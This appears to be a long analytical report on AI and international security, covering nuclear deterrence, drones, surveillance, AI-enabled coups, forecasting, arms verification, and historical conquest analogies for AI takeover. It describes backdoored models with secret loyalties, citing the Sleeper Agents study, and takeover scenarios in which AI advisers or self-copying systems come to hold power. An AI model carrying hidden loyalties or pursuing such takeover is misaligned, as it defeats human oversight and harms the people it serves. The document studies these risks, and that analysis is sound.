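Strategists disagree about whether an imperfect strike would be worth anything. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even a 95% effective first strike wouldn't change the basic stakes, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them. But American policy has long aimed to limit damage if deterrence fails, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, therefore argue that the United States should improve its ability to destroy adversaries' nuclear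 weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

AI is therefore more likely to weaken small arsenals than to disarm Russia. North Korea has fewer weapons to find and less money to replace them. But its leaders may need only a modest chance of destroying one American city to deter an invasion.

### The price of staying safe

A country that fears for its arsenal can protect it without matching its rival's AI. But some measures that help weapons survive also make accidents more likely. Launchers crash more often if they drive faster, and submarines that communicate less are harder to call back. If leaders expect to lose contact with their forces, they may let junior officers decide when to fire.

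Governments may also hand more of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to software to save time. The usual safeguard is that a person must approve any launch, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear states haven't agreed on what this means or how to enforce it. A person with three minutes to check a computer's warning may satisfy the rule while exercising little judgment.

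Whether countermeasures arrive in time depends on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly rivals adapt. A country will probably notice if its rival fills an ocean with sensors, but it may not notice if the rival's software suddenly gets better at analysing data the rival already has. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create such a lead, but expect armies to take much longer to test and adopt a new system than developers take to build it.

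### Acting on a rival's feared advantage

A state could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the decision to go to war depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

Suppose leaders think a rival's breakthrough would cost them 100 units of whatever they value, and that attacking the rival's data centres would cost 20. If they expect the attack to remove the danger completely, it looks worthwhile once they put the chance of a breakthrough above 20%. The real chance could be 2%. If they expect the attack to have only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 40%:

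20 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 0.4

The same calculation shows why gradual progress is safer. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, the weaker state loses little by waiting if AI's benefits grow steadily, but if they arrive abruptly, it may think this is its last chance to act.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which no government knows what its rivals can do. She prefers fast progress that others can observe, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies in the same collection that racing itself leads companies to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see the progress, so Brundage's objection has become stronger as companies keep their best models private.

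Mueller also gives reasons why a preventive attack might not happen. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy it, in which case destroying their data centres would make little sense. Governments can make an attack less attractive by protecting AI facilities, threatening to retaliate or offering to share some of the benefits. But protection is expensive, threats may not deter an attacker that thinks it can hide its responsibility for sabotage, and a rival may not believe a promise to share.

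The years after 1945 are somewhat reassuring, because the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and chose not to attack. Winter-Levy attributes this restraint partly to public opinion and the wish to avoid another war. But American leaders were ahead and could wait, while those who might attack AI facilities would probably fear that they were falling behind.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if technology makes one look more promising. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger similarly expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders overestimate how soon it will matter. Companies and analysts who exaggerate the military value of AI could therefore add to the danger, even if the technology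 falls short of their claims.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Most wars don't threaten a nuclear power's survival, so AI can affect who wins them without weakening nuclear deterrence. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person controlling each step. In the war in Ukraine, developers have automated some of these steps but rarely all of them.

Small attack drones usually need a radio link to a pilot. Jamming can break the link, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends. With an AI-guided drone, the pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight without the link. Other software compares the ground below with stored images so the drone can navigate without satellite signals.

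Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and crews may use the more expensive guided drones on different targets.

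In 2024, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that its factories made that year. The share has probably grown since. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also avoid jamming, and they need no AI. Most of the damage drones did in the first years of the war therefore came from cheap machines with human pilots.

Each improvement also leads the other side to adapt. As Weisiger notes, armies in Ukraine hang nets over roads and positions, and a net stops an AI-guided drone as well as any other. Drones don't last long at the front, so an army with better software still needs factories that can replace them quickly.

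Fearon guesses that better targeting will usually favour defenders, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. Drones helped Ukraine slow Russian advances, but helped Azerbaijan take territory from Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, where the defenders were less prepared for them. Weisiger expects many of the gains from faster decisions to come well before AGI. Autonomous weapons could therefore give a prepared army a large advantage over an unprepared one while AI is still narrow.

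### A ruler who needs fewer people

Nuclear weapons can deter foreign armies, but they don't protect citizens from their own government. Citizens' main protection has often been that rulers need soldiers to fire, police to make arrests, and officials to collect taxes. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. The elite unit they needed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

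Surveillance also used to require the cooperation of many people. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people in the country. People had to follow suspects, read their letters and write reports. Cameras and software can now do much of this work, so a government needs far fewer people, any of whom might warn a friend or change sides.

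*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition has helped the Chinese government in this way. The researchers combined data on protests and other unrest with records of local government purchases, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To test whether the AI reduced unrest, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually encourages protests led to less unrest in places that had bought more of this AI.

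Using the weather helps separate the effect of the technology from the reasons a place bought it. But places that bought more facial recognition may also have strengthened their police in other ways. The data also can't show whether people became less angry or only more afraid of the cameras. Even so, this is evidence that narrow AI can help a government stay in power.

The companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, including products for private customers, and were more likely to export. Unrest thus created demand for surveillance, and that demand helped the industry improve. None of this required general intelligence, but police were still needed to arrest the protesters that cameras identified.

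### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for cooperation almost completely. A small group might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only its leader. Someone who works on an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty that would remain after other people started using it. The leaders of an AI company or government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

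The plotters could come from an army, a government or an AI company. A head of state might use these systems to weaken courts and elections gradually, without a military coup. Some parts of the argument require far more capable AI than others.

| What the plotters need | Does it take near-AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of officials and opponents | No | Current software can already search faces and messages |
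| False reports that the coup has succeeded | No | Current software can already fake voices and video |
| A secret loyalty in an AI system | Partly | Developers can hide a simple trigger, but a long deception takes much more skill |
| Attacks on communications | Probably not | Current models can already attack simulated networks |
| A replacement for most soldiers | Largely | Drones can kill, but holding a city also means searching, arresting and negotiating |
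| A replacement for most officials | Yes | Running a state involves many kinds of work and constant exceptions |
| A secret lead in strategy and weapons design | Mostly | A large lead would probably require automated research |

There is some experimental evidence that AI models could have secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Such a trigger is far simpler than a plan to help one person take over a country, but the experiment shows that a model can behave well in ordinary tests and still contain a hidden instruction.

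The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that during a coup, officers often try to join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters benefit from making their victory look certain. Fake broadcasts could help them do this, though less so once officers know how easy broadcasts are to fake and wait for confirmation.

Plotters also don't need to replace everyone. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If automated systems reduce the number to three, it rises to 51%:

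0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to others. That makes figures that assume independent decisions rough, but it also makes it more valuable to remove the commanders most likely to refuse. A government could therefore become easier to seize long before AI can run it. Staying in power would be harder, because the plotters would still need people to keep the electricity on and food supplied.

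Military AI could also make a coup harder if developers train it to refuse illegal orders and let several independent groups check that training. Those groups would need to look for secret loyalties as well as ordinary mistakes. The checks would have to be in place before armies depend on these systems, because a leader who already controls an automated force can refuse to let anyone inspect it.

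## Could AI make people better at forecasting and agreeing first?

A leader who wrongly expects a rival to make a breakthrough may order an attack. Two governments that both want to limit military AI may fail because neither can check on the other. AI might reduce both dangers before AGI exists. Kokotajlo's 2020 list includes tools that predict events, tools that make promises believable and tools that help groups act together.

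### How a shared forecast could prevent a war

Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight, even though war harms both, because they disagree about who would win. Suppose two countries claim territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The first thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 60. The second thinks its own chance is 60%, so it won't accept less than 50. Their demands add up to 110, so no deal is possible. If both believed a forecast that gave the first country a 55% chance, the first would accept as little as 45 and the second 35, which leaves 20 to bargain over.

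A private forecast could have the opposite effect. If only one country knows that its rival's army will be weakest next spring, it can plan to attack then.

Tools for making promises believable could also do both good and harm. Kokotajlo suggested that lie detectors, narrow AI or blockchains might support agreements that courts can't or won't enforce, such as a promise to try hard. The same tools could make threats more believable. A state that could prove its missiles would launch automatically after an invasion might deter an attack, but it couldn't call off the launch if the alarm was false. Coordination tools, such as AI arbitrators and better voting systems, could help a cartel as much as a town council.

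### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says so averages 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 99% averages about 0.20.

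ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and half come from databases of figures such as share prices. Lower scores are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute later extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

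By July, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap between the superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though this doesn't prove that they are equally good.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with how people performed two years ago. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

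A more serious problem is that forecasters saw a market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what they would score by copying it. The calculation uses ForecastBench's 100-point index:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
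| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none of 527 entries demonstrably beat the market price, while 442 did demonstrably worse. Without the market price, the test models were barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Specialised systems that search for news should do better, but a minister who asks whether a rival is secretly breaking a treaty will have no market price to start from.

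### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. It beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

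The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covers only about four months. In a separate Metaculus comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best AI forecasters are close to the best people but not clearly ahead.

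AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than those of human experts. A superforecaster team can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Low prices make it harder for one side to monopolise good forecasts. But the best systems may cost more, and hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Veniamin Veselovsky, who co-founded the forecasting company Preseen, worries that Russia or China might have better systems.

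Governments also need answers about choices they haven't made yet, such as whether sanctions would make a war less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Even a correct answer can mislead, since war may be more common after sanctions because governments impose them on countries that already look dangerous.

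Forecasts of cause and effect are hard to test because nobody can rerun history. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what happens. Accurate forecasts in the game might not carry over to real politics. AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, the subject planners for AGI most need to understand.

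### Can AI help people agree?

People who accept the same forecast may still want different things. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

Small groups of British adults privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements that the group might support. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system counted these predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it in response.

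In 75 groups, the researchers also picked one member at random to act as mediator and offered that person a bonus for each of their statements the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

Across the wider study of 5,734 people, groups became less divided after AI mediation, but not after members simply read one another's opinions. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result provides little evidence about how the AI would compare with an experienced diplomat.

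The mediator's designers also have some power over the result, because they choose how to count the predicted votes, and a different rule could give more weight to a minority. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system represented minorities in proportion to their size at first, but gave them too much weight after the round of criticism.

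Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and they felt about equally heard in both cases. Pushing people toward consensus may also conflict with letting them reason freely, according to an argument by Volpe cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). And a group can endorse a vague statement without agreeing on what to do.

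The British participants risked nothing by agreeing. A government that accepts a limit on its weapons could lose a war if its rival cheats.

### Why an arms agreement can fail

Suppose two governments agree to limit military AI, but neither can see whether the other complies. In each pair of numbers, the first is how much the first government values the outcome, and the second is how much the other government values it.

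| | Second government complies | Second government cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First government complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First government cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first government does better by cheating, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both cheat and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both complied.

Inspections can change this if discovery ends the agreement before the cheat has gained anything. Both sides then return to racing and get 1. If the chance of discovery is p and the other side complies, cheating is worth this much on average:

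4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

Complying is worth 3, so it is the better choice once p is above one third. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but false alarms raise the share they must catch. If an honest government has a 20% chance of a false accusation that ends the deal, complying is worth only 2.6, and inspectors must catch more than 47% of violations.

The calculation fails if cheating brings an advantage before anyone discovers it. A missile programme takes years, but a few months of secret AI training might give a lasting lead.

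Software is also harder to inspect than missiles. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, and inspectors could count what they saw. A data centre that trains military AI may look just like one that runs a shopping assistant. Examining its records would show what it is used for, but could also reveal military secrets.

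An AI inspector might avoid this problem. It could read all the records and answer only one agreed question, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. It could then erase what it had read, which a human inspector can't do.

Confidential computation could help both sides trust the inspector. It uses hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The hardware can also prove which program ran. Cloud companies already sell this to protect customers' data. But researchers have broken several versions by tampering with the machine, and a government under inspection would probably have the machine in its own building. Each side would also have to check the inspector for hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore certain files.

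Using these tools to enforce limits on AI is still a proposal. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler suggests that AI could help design verification systems, with several differently biased systems checking one another's work. He wants governments to have plans ready for when uncertainty about AI makes competition look too dangerous, but doesn't ask them to change course now. AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* proposes using inspectors and chips with built-in checks so that an international deal wouldn't depend on trust.

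### Speeding up helpful tools on purpose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach known as differential technological development. Forethought applies this approach to AI and especially wants tools that help people understand the world to be developed early. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends accelerating tools for judgment, for coordination and for specific risks, partly by paying for the data those tools need.

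Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests preparing to spend well over $100 million on running AI models to study large strategic questions. It also suggests arranging access to computing power in advance and seeking informal commitments from decision-makers to use the results.

An earlier start helps only if it changes what is ready in time. Suppose funding brings an inspection system forward from 2031 to 2029. That matters a great deal if a destabilising weapon arrives in 2030, but not if it arrives in 2028, because the system would be late either way.

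One objection is that helpful tools also speed up AI research. Kokotajlo noted that prediction tools could improve the management of AI projects and attract investors. A tool that predicts which experiments will succeed would be valuable to any AI company. Forethought's answer is to favour tools that contribute little to building superintelligence. Inspection systems seem to fit that description better than forecasting tools do.

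Extra money may also not make better forecasting arrive much sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, and Liang's victory shows that one person can build a specialised system cheaply. Funders could probably achieve more by testing forecasts that depend on a choice, or by developing inspection, which has fewer customers.

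People might also trust these systems too much. A system could be accurate on hundreds of questions that resolve within four months and still be wrong about a war ten years away. It could also give a biased answer on the question that matters to its developer, even if its answers to every question people can check are unbiased. Forethought wants better ways to measure which tools deserve trust, but a good short-term record can't rule out either problem. If rival governments all relied on the same few models, they might also share the same mistake.

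Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts in decisions may now be harder than producing accurate ones. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that in public deliberation, an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them, which saves time but requires each person to trust their representative.

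As with other uses of AI, how soon people adopt these tools depends on how many of them have to agree. An intelligence agency can start using an AI forecaster on its own, but an inspection system needs rival governments to agree on the hardware, the software and the question it will answer. Without deliberate effort, tools that give one side an advantage will therefore probably spread before tools that help both sides keep an agreement.

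## Can a modest lead bring dominance, as some historical cases suggest?

Tools that give one side an advantage are most dangerous if a small advantage can grow into control over everyone else. A common view is that it can't, because taking over the world requires being stronger than the rest of the world combined. On this view, an actor would have to start out very strong, like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for years.

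Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue against the view that an AI would need a large lead in capability to take over the world. In a later review of the piece, he called one version of this view the "China Argument". The argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most capable person to do so.

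Kokotajlo thinks this argument rests on a wrong idea of how conquest works, and that the mistake affects estimates of risk. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, put the chance of AI taking over the world at only 40%, even assuming it had already escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who thinks a takeover needs less than overwhelming strength would probably give a higher figure.

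### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, perhaps 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs, then entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants drove him out, and his forces suffered heavy losses. He returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and a far larger native army, and the city fell in August 1521 after a siege of nearly three months.

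Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother and was camped nearby with tens of thousands of soldiers. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. The next year he executed Atahualpa and occupied the capital, Cuzco, with help from Atahualpa's enemies. The Incas rebelled in 1536 and kept a separate state in the mountains until 1572 (John Hemming, *The Conquest of the Incas*, 1970).

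Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portugal's forces in the Indian Ocean, where he wanted ports that would let Portugal control the sea trade. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and secured Hormuz in 1515.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | Tlaxcala and others, 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Rival Inca nobles and peoples the Incas had conquered | Opponents of local rulers, such as the Hindu privateer Timoji at Goa |
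| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | One before he arrived | None that helped him |
| What he took | The Aztec capital and much of its empire | The Inca capital and most of its empire | Ports |

### What Kokotajlo concluded

Kokotajlo argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only slightly better technology and diplomacy, even when it knows little about the place and its members fight each other. Cortés, for example, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that the governor had sent to arrest him, then recruited the survivors.

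The Spaniards' weapons helped, but they weren't overwhelming. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that guns took about two minutes to reload, so the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. Many also swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, since he used much the same plan.

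He describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies, who help win the next one. For example, suppose a leader starts with 500 followers and gains half as many again after every success. After 14 successes he has about 146,000:

500 × 1.5¹⁴ ≈ 146,000

But he has to win all 14 times. If he has a 90% chance each time, he succeeds in about 23% of attempts, compared with fewer than 1% if he has a 70% chance. A modest improvement in skill can therefore greatly affect the final result, though even a skilled leader needs luck.

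Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover that works in the same way, with people fighting other people rather than robots. A group with AI advisers could defeat groups without them, and the advisers could end up in charge. He thinks better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda might be enough, without any new physical technology.

### How much did disease do?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and measles, but the peoples of the Americas had none. A few years before Pizarro invaded Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor and his heir. Their deaths led to the civil war between Atahualpa and his brother.

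Kokotajlo replied that disease couldn't make up for so large a difference in numbers. If 500 men invade an empire of five million, they are outnumbered 10,000 to one, and if disease kills 90% of the empire's people, they are still outnumbered 1,000 to one.

Barnett thought this greatly underestimated the damage. A society that loses 90% of its people also loses commanders, harvests and much of its ability to act together, so its strength could fall by much more than 90%.

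| Loss of strength | Remaining odds against the invaders |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 to 1 |
| 40% | 6,000 to 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 to 1 |

The last row would need almost no explanation beyond the Spaniards' equipment. Kokotajlo says that if he had seen only a list of that equipment, he would have guessed that the Spaniards could defeat a force about ten times their size.

But the Aztecs didn't lose 99.9% of their strength. The first epidemic in Mexico may have killed 40% or 50% of the population, and losses neared 90% only after repeated epidemics over several generations. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlán in late 1520, after Cortés had held one emperor hostage and won Tlaxcala's support. It killed the next emperor within months, but the Aztecs chose another and defended the city until August 1521.

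Barnett's argument fits Peru better, because the epidemic helped divide the empire before Pizarro arrived. Even there, Atahualpa had a large army when Pizarro captured him, so the Incas hadn't lost the ability to organise.

The historian Matthew Restall takes a position between the two in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He attributes the conquest mostly to a combination of disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks expeditions like these would probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

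Kokotajlo points out that the Black Death killed a similar share of Europeans, and he knows of no case in which a small group of outsiders took over a European kingdom as a result. The comparison is imperfect because plague killed Europe's invaders as readily as its defenders, while smallpox largely spared the Spaniards.

Africa is also hard to interpret. Europeans conquered most of it only in the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs. Tropical diseases killed European soldiers until quinine protected them from malaria, and sleeping sickness killed their horses. Barnett took this as evidence that disease mattered more than weapons. Kokotajlo answered that if disease kept Europeans out, the late conquest is not evidence that their weapons and diplomacy were too weak. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that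 a modest advantage is enough only when there is no larger obstacle.

Kokotajlo first responded to the criticism by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption, at least". Barnett thought this made the claim almost trivial, since nobody doubts that an organised group can take over a society in disarray. Kokotajlo replied that civil wars and rebellions are common enough for the claim to matter. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the limit. If Restall is right about the importance of disease, he was wrong to withdraw it for Mexico and Peru.

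### Whose war was it?

Cortés had between 80 and 200 native warriors for every Spaniard at the final siege of Tenochtitlán, which made his army about as large as the one defending the city. The usual story of 500 men defeating millions omits these allies.

Restall argues that the native peoples of Mexico never thought of themselves as one side. Tlaxcala had its own war against the Aztecs, and from its point of view, its leaders were using Cortés to help fight that war at least as much as he was using them.

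Kokotajlo accepts that allies did most of the fighting, and thinks this supports his argument. Outsiders who can persuade others to fight for them need much less strength of their own. But their contribution still has to be large enough to change who wins. An AI adviser that made one of two equally matched alliances 5% stronger might decide a war. The same help would do little for a rebel group facing an army 50 times its size.

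It is less obvious why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. Cortés had claimed to represent a powerful king, and ships kept bringing more Spaniards after the victory. Epidemics kept killing the allies along with everyone else, so Tlaxcala grew weaker as the Spaniards grew stronger. An AI system that could copy itself might gain on its human allies in a similar way.

Spanish control was also far from complete. For years the Spaniards governed through local nobles and collected existing taxes, and Tlaxcala kept special privileges. The last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. Kokotajlo replies that the important moment is when resistance stopped having a realistic chance, which may have been long before the Spaniards controlled every village. He reasons the same way in his argument about the point of no return.

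Britain's East India Company may be a closer parallel to an AI company. In 1757 its commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, faced about 50,000 soldiers at Plassey with roughly 3,000 of his own. He had secretly arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's leading generals, to hold back his troops. Clive won, put Mir Jafar on the throne, and within eight years the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. A private firm gained control of a rich state by backing one faction inside it, though it already had its own army and the support of the British navy.

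### The limits of Portuguese power

Albuquerque matters to Kokotajlo's argument because neither plague nor civil war explains his success. His opponents also had guns, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and artillery.

But Albuquerque captured ports, while the great land empires of Asia remained far too strong for Portugal to conquer. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian powers at this time. The Portuguese did well at sea partly because the strongest Asian rulers cared mainly about land. Where they met a strong state, they usually had to accept its terms. Chinese fleets drove them off in the early 1520s, for example, and the Portuguese later settled at Macau only with Chinese permission.

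Kokotajlo replies that a port can still be a remarkable conquest. Malacca was a state with many more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. But a small force can find it much easier to hold a few valuable places than to rule a continent. By analogy, a small group with AI could more plausibly seize a bottleneck, such as an important network, than govern everyone who depends on it.

In 1513, Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port that guarded the route into the Red Sea, and failed to take it. Without Aden, Portugal couldn't close off that route, and spices kept reaching Europe through it. Kokotajlo nevertheless writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513.

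### The expeditions that failed

Anyone who looks for spectacular conquests will find people who succeeded. Kokotajlo argues that he didn't pick his cases unfairly, because three such successes from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also says he hadn't heard of Albuquerque until after he had studied Cortés and Pizarro. He predicted that similar conquests had happened at about the same time, searched for one and found Albuquerque's.

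The prediction is some evidence of a real pattern. But it concerns whether other successes exist, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed. Three winners among ten similar groups would be a success rate of 30%, and three among 300 would be 1%, but the winners' stories would be equally impressive in both cases.

When asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, often of hunger. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier led the force sent to arrest Cortés, led one of them. In 1528 he took about 300 men inland from the Florida coast, and only four are known to have survived. Kokotajlo notes that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas, so these parties didn't fail against a comparable opponent. A large empire may even have been easier to take over, since an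 invader could capture its ruler and find many subjects who hated him. The Spaniards took much longer to defeat the Maya, who were divided.

Luck could also have produced the 14 successes in the earlier example. A leader with a 70% chance of success at each step would succeed at all 14 only about 0.7% of the time. But if 300 such leaders tried, we would expect about two to do so, and historians would write mostly about those two.

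### Japan had time to learn

In 1853 Americans arrived in Japan with four warships and demanded that it open its ports. They had steamships and guns that Japan couldn't match, and the technological gap was probably wider than the one between Albuquerque and his opponents. Western countries forced Japan to sign unfavourable treaties, but none conquered it.

In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japanese reformers overthrew their government. They bought foreign machines, hired foreign experts and built a modern army and navy. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

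Japan had advantages that the Aztecs lacked. Its leaders knew that Britain had recently defeated China in the First Opium War, and Dutch traders had supplied them with Western books for generations. Rivalry among the Western powers also limited what any one of them could take. Japan's case partly supports Kokotajlo, because its experience and information may have made up for its weaker technology. But it also shows that a large technological lead needn't bring conquest if the weaker side has time to copy the technology.

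The Incas began to adapt too. During their rebellion of 1536 they destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but by then the Spaniards held Cuzco and had many native allies. People's chance of defending against an AI system may similarly depend on how fast they learn from their first encounters with it.

### If 30 years was once enough

Before he wrote about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from the history of industry that an ordinary lead in AI might be enough for dominance. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* responds to people who expect a soft, or slow, takeoff to prevent any single project from gaining such power. They think many projects would improve together, and weaker ones could unite against the leader.

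He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the industrial revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and asked how long a lead a country would have needed to dominate during the industrial era. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. By 1860, for example, new iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete.

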